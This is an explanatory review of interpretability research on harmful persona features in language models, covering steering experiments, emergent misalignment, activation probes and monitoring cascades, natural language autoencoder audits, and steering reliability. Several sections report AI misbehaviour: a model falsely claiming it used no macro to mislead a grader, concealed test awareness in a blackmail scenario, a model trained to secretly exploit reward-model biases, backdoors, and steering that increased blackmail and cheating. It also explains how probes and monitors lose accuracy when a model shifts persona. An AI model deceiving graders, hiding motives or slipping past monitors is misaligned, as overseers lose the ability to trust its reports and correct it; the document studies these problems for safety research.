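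In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models give sycophantic answers in order to please the user. They told four frontier models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief swayed the models about equally in both cases. The models also accepted the same wrong claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 also accepted a trustworthy source much less often (27% compared with 98%). In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to useful corrections.

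Much factual sycophancy may therefore come from giving too much weight to any claim in the prompt, which requires no theory of mind. Of these findings, the separate representations of the two speakers' emotions and of the user's beliefs best deserve to be called theory of mind, though only in a limited sense. A stronger case would need an experiment showing that changing the model's representation of the user's beliefs makes it correct a misconception it would otherwise have left alone, without changing its own answer about the facts.

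## Do the features cause the behaviour?

If a probe can predict a user's belief from a model's activations, the model doesn't necessarily use that information when it responds. Likewise, finding a feature for malice or sarcasm doesn't show that it causes malicious or sarcastic responses. The claim that a feature "controls" harmful behaviour can mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

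| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature accompanies the behaviour | Compare its activity when the model does and doesn't behave harmfully |
| The feature can produce the behaviour | Strengthen it in a well-behaved model |
| The feature is needed for the behaviour | Remove it from a model that misbehaves |
| The feature is the normal route to the behaviour | Show that harm arises through it, at its ordinary strength, when nobody is steering |

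A toy example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that the harmfulness of a model's answers is the sum of two features, harm = m + r, where m is a malice feature that researchers have found and r is something they haven't. Bad training raises m from 0 to 1 and r from 0 to 3, so harm rises from 0 to 4. The malice feature accompanies the harm. It can also produce it, because steering m to 4 in the original model gives the same total. But removing m from the trained model only lowers harm from 4 to 3. The share removed is

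(effect before removal − effect after removal) / effect before removal = (4 − 3) / 4 = 25%

Someone who ran only the first two tests would have concluded that m explained everything.

### 126 features in four models

Vetter and colleagues ran the broadest version of those two tests in August 2026. They fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned separate copies on good advice in the same field. The copies trained on bad advice had misalignment rates between 16.7% and 35.0%, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good advice. They then compared the features of the bad-advice and good-advice copies of each model. This is cleaner than OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o before and after training, because changes that come only from training on medical text, for example, should cancel out.

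Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had no obvious connection to harm. They responded to particular words, the format of the prompt or the structure of a conversation. The researchers read the labels, picked about 30 suspicious features per model and used each one to steer the well-behaved copies.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misalignment with that feature | Highest rate after bad training |
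|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The strongest Gemma 3 feature activates on requests for an "uncensored" or evil AI, much like OpenAI's toxic persona latent. When steered with it, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. The three strongest Gemma 2 features each produced a different bad answer to the same question: a wish to be worshipped by everyone, rules about how men and women should behave, and a call to mass mobilisation. This fits the idea that misalignment can come from several characters.

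Random features caused almost no misaligned answers. The published averages for them cover only the three smaller models, but a rate of 62.1% is hard to attribute to chance in any model. So some features can produce misaligned answers, but these rates were measured at each feature's most effective strength and don't establish how much harm the features do at their ordinary strength. The strongest Gemma 3 feature produced far more misalignment than bad training did, which suggests that steering pushed it well beyond the level it reaches by itself.

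### A bigger change is not a bigger cause

How much a feature changed during bad training did not predict its effect when steered. In Gemma 3, a feature for sarcastic asides was among the 32 that rose furthest in all three fields, but steering with it produced a misalignment rate of only 11.3%. The harmful jailbreak persona ranked between 87th and 120th. A feature for advocating lethal force ranked 4,063rd after medical training and became less active after security training, yet steering with it produced a misalignment rate of 12.5%. OpenAI had found the same in GPT-4o. A feature's activity is therefore weak evidence about its effects, even in a carefully controlled comparison.

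How strongly a feature induced misalignment didn't predict how well it could suppress it either. When Vetter and colleagues steered the misaligned Gemma 3 models away from the harmful jailbreak persona, misalignment fell from 35.0% to 5.4% in the medical model and from 27.1% to 6.3% in the security model, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal one. A feature for AI colonising other worlds or peoples (labelled "AI Colonization Briefing") induced less misalignment, but steering away from it brought the legal model down to 8.8%. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, steering away from the strongest inducers did not consistently reduce misalignment across the three fields. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the feature matches what drives the misalignment in that model. If so, two models that give equally bad answers may do so for different reasons.

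Even the successful cases don't show that the harm depended on the feature, because steering away from a feature can do more than remove it. In the toy example, subtracting 4 from m gives m = −3 and brings total harm to 0, although m had contributed only 1. Strong enough steering can therefore cancel harm from other sources, which may be why such different features seem to work equally well. In the Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, steering away from a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment from 27.5% to close to 1%. Steering *towards* a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it to 1.3%. The misalignment may have required both the presence of megalomania and the absence of politeness, or the steering may just have been strong enough in each case, and these experiments don't show which.

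### Text that activates a feature without causing harm

The same team then looked for the kind of writing a model might have learned these features from. They measured how active each of 23 misalignment-causing features was on a million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics. They used these pages as a substitute for the models' real training data, which isn't public. The pages that most strongly activated some features described fictional villains, or people who dominate and coerce others. Features for sarcasm were active on mocking prose about almost any subject.

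To test whether a feature alone is enough to make a model misaligned, the researchers trained models on the 1,000 pages that activate each feature most. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in 8 it rose enough to rank among the top 200 changes. But the models did not become reliably misaligned, and their answers often read like web pages instead of replies.

A page about a villain doesn't look like a chatbot's answer, so for three of the features the researchers had a language model write a fitting question for each page. Another model cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. Training on these pairs still produced little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

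Using the pages only as inspiration did work. GPT-4o-mini read each page and wrote a new question and answer on its theme. Training Gemma 3 on a thousand of these pairs gave it a misalignment rate of 10.4%, with incoherence still under the 10% limit. The method also worked across models, as Gemma 2 reached 10.8% when trained on pairs inspired by the pages for a Gemma 3 feature. Pairs inspired by random pages gave Gemma 3 a rate of only 4.0% under the same training settings, so the content of the pages mattered. But content alone wasn't enough. The effect also depended on either the question-and-answer form or something about the way a language model writes, and Vetter and colleagues can't say which.

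The runs on raw pages are useful for the causal question because the feature rose but coherent misalignment didn't follow. One explanation is that the rise was too small. Another, which I find more plausible given the evidence about emotion vectors, is that a feature can be active because the model is writing *about* a villain rather than *as* one.

Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the Assistant's role, and that made-up answers in a chatbot's format would do this efficiently.

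### Taking the feature away

Nadaf comes closer to testing whether a feature is needed by studying the reckless directions in Qwen2.5-14B. Adding them to the untouched model raised its misalignment rate step by step from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. The reckless directions can therefore produce the behaviour.

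Removing the directions during training had a different effect from removing them afterwards. As described earlier, removal throughout training prevented misalignment entirely, though the model also failed to learn the bad advice. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model only while it wrote its answers, 36% of the misalignment disappeared (margin of error 17% to 52%). Removing random directions had no such effect.

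These results look much like the toy example. Adding the directions can produce more misalignment than bad training does, but removing them from the badly trained model leaves about two thirds of its misalignment. The remaining misalignment may come from something other than these directions. The removal may also have been incomplete, since it covered only 3 of the model's 48 layers and later layers could have rebuilt what was removed.

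### A scholar in the year 1500

A feature can follow a persona closely and still have little effect on the persona's answers. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to speak as a European scholar in 1500. In this role, the models affirmed 41–89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3–6% without it. Truth probe readings on the same falsehoods also shifted towards "true".

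Removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0–13%. If the role changed the answers by changing what the model represents as true, removing those directions should have brought back the modern answers. Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect.

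An earlier study, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, compared falsehoods that people of a character's era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe. The probes consistently rejected the believed falsehoods less strongly, which makes it less likely that they were simply rejecting all falsehoods less strongly. That study established that the truth readings accompany the role, but Ghosh's removals suggest that the answers mostly don't depend on those readings.

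Ghosh is confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism. Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the same information may survive in another copy or in a form those probes can't detect. The character was also a scholar with outdated beliefs, so the result may not apply to malicious characters. According to MATS, a research fellowship programme, the earlier study also induced characters by fine-tuning and through emergent misalignment, and found that the methods differed widely in how far the model internalised the character's beliefs. A character produced by bad training may therefore work differently from one requested in a prompt.

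The gap between detecting a feature and using it to change behaviour also appears for features other than truth. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports it in a 70-billion-parameter model that writes a heading before each step of its work. A probe could perfectly separate headings for code from headings for reasoning, but the direction that separated them best was not the most effective one for steering.

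### What a model says and what it does

Vetter and colleagues judge a model only by what it says, but a feature that makes a model talk like a villain might not make it act like one. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this difference directly for risk-taking, a milder trait.

The researchers used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the models' self-descriptions with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks, and their behaviour with two gambling tasks from psychology. In one task, the player turns over cards for points and loses if a bad card comes up. In the other, the player earns more with each pump of a balloon, until it bursts. The researchers added the same vector at the same strength in the questionnaires and the tasks, and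 counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

The result depended on how they had made the vector:

| Source of the vector | Effect on the gambling tasks | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking or outgoing person | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
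| Instructions to take risks in a named task | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

The vectors in the top row matter most because one of them follows the persona-vector method. That vector made the models describe themselves as bolder but didn't change how they gambled, even with stronger steering.

Vectors from task instructions affect both gambling tasks, but much of this effect seems to come from cues about things other than risk. The instruction "Flip as many cards as possible", for example, contains a cue about quantity as well as one about risk. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for cues like quantity, the vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the gambling tasks. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%, but they hardly carried over from one gambling task to the other, so they may not represent a general tendency to take risks either.

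The directions that changed self-description and those that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular, which makes it possible to combine them:

v ∝ (1 − β) × B + β × S

Here B is a direction that changes behaviour, S is a direction that changes self-description, and β sets the balance between them. When B and S both pointed towards risk, or both away from it, behaviour and self-description moved together in 91% of cases. Reversing the sign of S moved them in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model's self-description could become more cautious while its behaviour became riskier.

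Nobody has run this experiment on malice, and the results for risk come from small models making single decisions. Some vectors do change harmful actions. For example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a "desperate" vector made it blackmail and cheat more often. But a study that measures a harmful persona only through a model's opinions and wishes doesn't show whether the persona would affect the model's work.

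### What would establish the normal route

Two of the four claims hold for harmful persona features. These features accompany misalignment in models trained on artificial bad advice, and a minority of them can produce misaligned answers. Evidence from one model partly supports the claim that they are needed. In that model, the reckless directions may be essential for learning the bad character, but they account for only about a third of its later expression. No one has shown that misalignment usually arises through these features.

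*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) most clearly shows the difficulty of using ordinary steering to establish that a feature causes a behaviour. It studies two harmless tasks: putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. For each task, it compares a prompt with correct examples to one with scrambled examples. The difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, measured at one layer, is the natural change that comes with doing the task properly.

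A steering vector could restore much of the correct behaviour on the scrambled prompt, but only when it was 77 times as large as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At natural size, the vector had almost no effect, and nor did copying in the natural activation at that layer. The oversized vector produced the right answers without recreating the state in which the model normally produces them. Hewitt's counterexamples, in which one vector has different effects at different strengths, are another reason to distrust conclusions drawn from oversized steering vectors.

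Shih and colleagues also give an example of better evidence. They trained models to follow a puzzle by writing down its state after every move, then changed the internal record of one state while leaving the written text alone. In the two versions of the puzzle, the main model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the next move was different, the result changed accordingly. The model was evidently computing from the altered record. The wrong answer "beer" was similar evidence that a model used ordering IDs in stories about belief.

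A comparable experiment for harmful personas could start with two copies of a model, one trained on bad advice and one on good advice in the same field. Both would process the same question and the same partial answer. Researchers would then exchange only the part of the activations that lies along the persona features, at the strength it naturally has:

h_new = W h_bad + (I − W) h_good

As before, W keeps the part in the chosen directions and I − W keeps the rest. If the harmful behaviour normally arises through these features, the well-behaved copy should now give harmful answers about as often as the badly trained one, and the reverse exchange should stop the badly trained copy from giving them. The exchange would have to cover every layer where the features appear, so that later layers couldn't rebuild them.

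The test would be stronger if it predicted the kind of harm as well as the amount. GPT-4o gave more satirical answers after training on obviously wrong advice than after training on subtly wrong advice. If sarcasm features cause this difference, swapping them between the two models should swap how satirical their answers are without changing their other errors. A general disturbance that only weakened the Assistant would not have this effect.

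Researchers should choose the features before they see the test results, and score what the model does in tasks as well as what it says. Nadaf compared the reckless directions with the same number of random ones, but a random direction usually carries much less of a model's activity. A fairer control would swap directions that carry as much activity as the reckless ones.

Costa and Vicente propose a companion experiment to test their rival explanation, that bad training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They would train a model on harmful data while rewarding it for keeping different characters' questionnaire answers as distinct as they were before. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, a failure to keep characters apart could not be the cause.

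## Can a harmful trait be detected before it shows?

A detector can use a feature that is correlated with harmful behaviour but doesn't cause it, as long as the correlation holds in conversations and models unlike the ones researchers tested.

People want detectors for three purposes. A company may want to flag a harmful answer during a live conversation, ideally before the user reads it, and researchers can usually collect labelled examples of the harm for this. A company may also want to know whether a round of training has changed a model's character, in which case researchers can compare the model with its earlier version. An auditor may want to find a trait that nobody had thought to look for, and may have neither labelled examples nor an earlier version to compare.

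### Probes built on the Assistant

Probes suit live conversations because they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations, and a probe only multiplies and adds them. But researchers usually build probes and persona vectors while the model is speaking as the Assistant, so they may be less reliable when the model departs from that character to adopt a harmful persona. Lu and colleagues found that models can also leave the Assistant character in emotional conversations without being asked to.

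*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether a trait's direction stays the same when the persona changes. The researchers prompted models to adopt various personas and extracted the trait vectors again under each one. A trait such as assertiveness was represented differently under different personas, and these differences coincided with changes in how well probes worked and what steering did. The researchers infer that probes may get worse as a model moves away from the Assistant, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

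*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much carries over, though for preferences rather than harmful traits. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to score how strongly it favoured each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activation at the end of each task's text. On tasks left out of its training, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87.

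The researchers then prompted the model to play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. Kross's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the Assistant's (−0.146). The Assistant's probe still predicted Kross's preferences with a correlation of +0.243, whereas a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have scored below zero. In all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another character's choices, the probe did better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest.

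Something carries over, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. The predictions also leaned towards the character used in training. When Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on one non-Assistant character to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the training character and 0.43 with those of the character actually speaking. Training on four characters instead of one, with the total number of tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation for an unfamiliar character from 0.49 to 0.71.

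The probe measures something closer to "good in the eyes of whoever is speaking" than to "good". The researchers compared answers that fulfilled harmful requests with answers to harmless requests on the same topics. On average, the harmful answers scored 4.52 points lower when the Assistant was speaking, but 1.15 points higher when the speaker was Kross, a character who liked giving them. A monitor that flagged low scores would have caught the Assistant's harmful answers but missed Kross's.

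All these characters came from prompts. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, to be a sadist, and the probes no longer transferred between characters. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the Assistant's, although each probe worked well on its own character. This result is discouraging because emergent misalignment also comes from training. But probes did transfer between fine-tuned characters in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so the failure may be due to Qwen's size or design, or to this particular training. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with a probe for malice.

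### What the laboratories run

Probes are already used in commercial chatbots. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a team at Google added them to the versions of Gemini in production. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use cascades in which a probe screens everything and a slower, more expensive check examines whatever looks suspicious. The newsletter also reports that probes cost orders of magnitude less than using a language model as the classifier and are robust enough against jailbreaks for real products.

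OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor the AI agents it runs internally. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes activation probes as "layer 0". The layers above them are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

None of the three companies is known to monitor persona features in a live product. The probes whose targets are public look for misuse, such as jailbreaks and cyberattacks. OpenAI's system is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, which is closer to detecting harmful personas, but "activation probes" can measure almost anything, so the term does not establish that the system monitors persona features.

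Misuse is easier to detect because a company can write down what it forbids and label examples. But each detector is narrow. The one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies one cyberattack policy to one model, and extending the method to biological weapons would require new training data, a new policy and new evaluations. A language model acting as judge labeled the data, and the researchers excluded any passage it didn't label from both training and testing. If those passages were the ambiguous ones, the detector's accuracy on ambiguous cases is unknown. Its resistance to a model that tries to evade it is also unknown, because the experiments dealt with users who misuse a model.

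SAEs seem to add little here too. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that bioweapons classifiers built on SAE features had advantages in a few situations but were more complicated to use than those built on raw activations.

### One conversation in ten thousand

Rare traits create a problem that better probes only partly solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful persona appears in one conversation out of 10,000. A probe catches 99% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, the results would be as follows:

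| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful persona present | 100 | 99 |
| No harmful persona | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The probe misses only one harmful conversation, but just 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if r is the share of conversations with the trait, d the share of those that the probe catches and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

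When harmful cases are rare, a detector's false positive rate matters far more than the share of harmful cases it catches. AUROC, the usual score for a probe, doesn't depend on how rare those cases are. DeepMind's linear probe for harmful intent scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, but a company couldn't tell from that score how many of its alarms would be false.

A sensible response is a cascade, which runs a second, more resource-intensive check only on flagged conversations. Suppose this check keeps 95% of the real cases among the 10,098 flagged conversations and wrongly keeps 1% of the others. About 94 real cases and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, and the second check has processed only 1% of the traffic. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both flag villains written for a novel as harmful personas, the second check will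 keep most of the first one's false alarms.

If a probe weakens when the persona changes, it catches fewer harmful conversations but raises just as many false alarms, because almost all of those come from the ordinary Assistant, on which the probe was built. If the probe caught 60% of the harmful conversations instead of 99%, 60 of the company's 10,059 alarms would be real, and its staff would probably notice no difference.

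### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer checking a newly trained model has to judge one model rather than a million conversations, and can usually compare it with the version from before training. Earlier work gave some reason for optimism about early detection, since the activity of OpenAI's toxic persona latent rose before any misaligned answers appeared.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave easily found traces in a model's activations, even when the model is reading unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations before and after such fine-tuning, using only the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it produce text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An auditor could therefore learn what a model had been trained on without guessing the right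 question. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects at once, though, and may not leave such a clear trace.

A change in a model's safety training is harder to recognise. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner that measures how far apart harmful and harmless content are in a model's activations. Some ways of removing a model's safeguards collapse or rotate this separation, but others leave it intact. The scanner classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly (71%), a sample so small that one result changes the figure by seven percentage points. The bigger problem is that a scanner of this kind has no change to detect when a modification leaves the separation intact.

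*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to map which traits training has encouraged in open-weight models and which it has suppressed. For clinicians, the traits that came naturally to the models matched what experts considered desirable in 16 of 17 cases. The standard procedure could not extract a vector for some traits, presumably because the models wouldn't display them, which the procedure requires. But the researchers could recover such a direction by using a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model. So if an audit with the standard procedure finds no vector for cruelty, the model may still represent it.

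### Neurons as detectors

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's neurons could detect harmful text without labelled examples or extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons for each kind of harmful text. The selection used the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions of the neuron, and a readout of what it adds to the model's output.

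These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company with good data should therefore train a probe. The neurons look more useful for new kinds of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

Comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning may help auditors detect a harmful trait before it shows. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had deliberately given a fault. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Some had emergent misalignment. Others had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap identified neurons behind the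 trained behaviours and used the comparison to build auditing methods that work from the model's weights. Working from the weights is useful for finding backdoors because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could chat with the model for weeks without seeing anything wrong. The fine-tuning had mostly repurposed existing neurons, which fits the idea that bad training draws on characters the model already has.

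The same study gives a reason not to trust a model just because it behaves well in tests. It examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor instead of removing it. A harmful trait might also survive training that seems to have removed it, as happened when GPT-4o's misalignment returned in conversations about coding.

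### Turning activations into words

All these tools work best for an auditor who has some idea what to look for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are meant for cases where the auditor has none. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation:

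activation h → description z → rebuilt activation ĥ

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a piece of English in place of the list of active latents. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't train the verbalizer on correct answers. They reward it for descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately. To measure success, they use the share of variation that the rebuilt activations explain:

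share explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both copies are first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

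### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and still got a reply in Russian. They suspected faulty training data, and found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. It is hard to see which probe would have led an auditor to that explanation.

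In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum to do with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A second method, which traces how features affect an answer, supported their account. It indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool.

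The most important finding for safety is that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and never wrote that the situation might be artificial, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned any suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude's website. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may not behave well elsewhere. OpenAI faces the same difficulty, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing fixed tests with monitoring and with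 audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Since nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions and checked whether their readings of test awareness changed too. The readings rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to sound more like real requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged in all 11 evaluations. The readings therefore seem to reflect something real. Their absolute level is less informative, because the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the whole answer as test-aware if a single description mentioned a test. In the blackmail scenario, this procedure found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, since the sample often missed the relevant passage.

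The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, came closer to catching a harmful trait. The model was told to complete a task without macros (small programs that automate steps), but it used one and added a line to its work saying it hadn't. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the descriptions characterized the line as a way to mislead a grader.

### A hidden motive, found one time in seven

A benchmark gives a better idea of how often the method works. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motive. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Some biases were silly, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and some were harmful, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of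 these biases and to hide that it was doing so. This is a form of sycophancy directed at the reward model instead of the user.

An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. With an NLA, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. When it succeeded, it typically asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found descriptions that labelled the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. SAEs had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but did not reliably help the agent find the motive that connected them.

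This is a large improvement over a near-zero success rate, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. An NLA trained on a layer around the middle of the model produced terms for the hidden motive, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced terms only for individual biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the agent could search the pretraining documents that described the invented study, ordinary search did well and the NLA added nothing.

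### How far to trust a description

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. One description of a couplet about a rabbit included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. The verbalizer's description of a passage on Korean historical records might include a king whom the passage doesn't mention. An auditor can easily catch errors like these by reading the original text, but a false statement about the model's motives is much harder to check.

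Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some rules of thumb for judging which claims are true. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Removing a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training, so more of the same training probably won't lower it. The rules might not hold for claims about motives, because the researchers could test them only on claims about the text.

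Because the verbalizer is a whole language model, it can add inferences of its own. If an activation contains "secret affair" and "about to be shut down", a capable verbalizer might write "blackmail" whether or not the model under study had represented it. A linear probe can pick up the wrong pattern, but it can't make this kind of inference. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For instance, a model may be unable to describe the trigger of its own backdoor, even where other methods can detect it.

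NLAs require too much computation for general monitoring. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so auditors can't completely cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens and have to choose which passages to read. For now, the practical approach is to use an NLA to form a suspicion and a tool that needs less computation to test it. The two may eventually merge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training a reconstructor to turn a written description of a trait directly into a probe. An auditor who had just found an unexpected trait could then start monitoring for it without first collecting examples.

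## Can steering control a running chatbot?

A developer who finds a harmful trait in a chatbot that people already use can retrain the model, which takes time, or try to correct the trait by steering the model while it runs. Steering needs little extra computation, and the developer can switch it off at any time.

To be reliable, steering would have to change the trait on nearly every prompt, by an amount the developer can predict. It would also have to leave the model's other abilities and safeguards intact and keep working in long conversations. Anyone who runs a chatbot can instead write "do not flatter the user" in the system prompt, so steering is useful only where it works better than such an instruction or adds to its effect. On AxBench, prompting outperformed every steering method.

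### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about a single trait or attitude, and two models that are now old, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured how far the model leaned towards the answer that shows the trait:

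lean = logit of the answer with the trait − logit of the other answer

They then varied the strength of a difference-of-means vector from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope is positive if steering has the intended effect and negative if it has the opposite effect.

A positive average slope can hide questions on which steering backfired. For example, slopes of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −1 average 1, despite two negative slopes. In several of the 40 sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Some of the variation between questions arose merely because the vectors often worked better when the answer with the trait had a particular label ("A" or "B"), even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training data. Most vectors still worked after a change of system prompt or user message, but usually less well. They carried over best when the model already behaved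 similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for safety, because a developer would most want the vector to work when the model is behaving unusually.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions and the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst. The researchers tried seven ways of writing the training prompts and none was clearly better, so the result seems to depend mainly on the trait.

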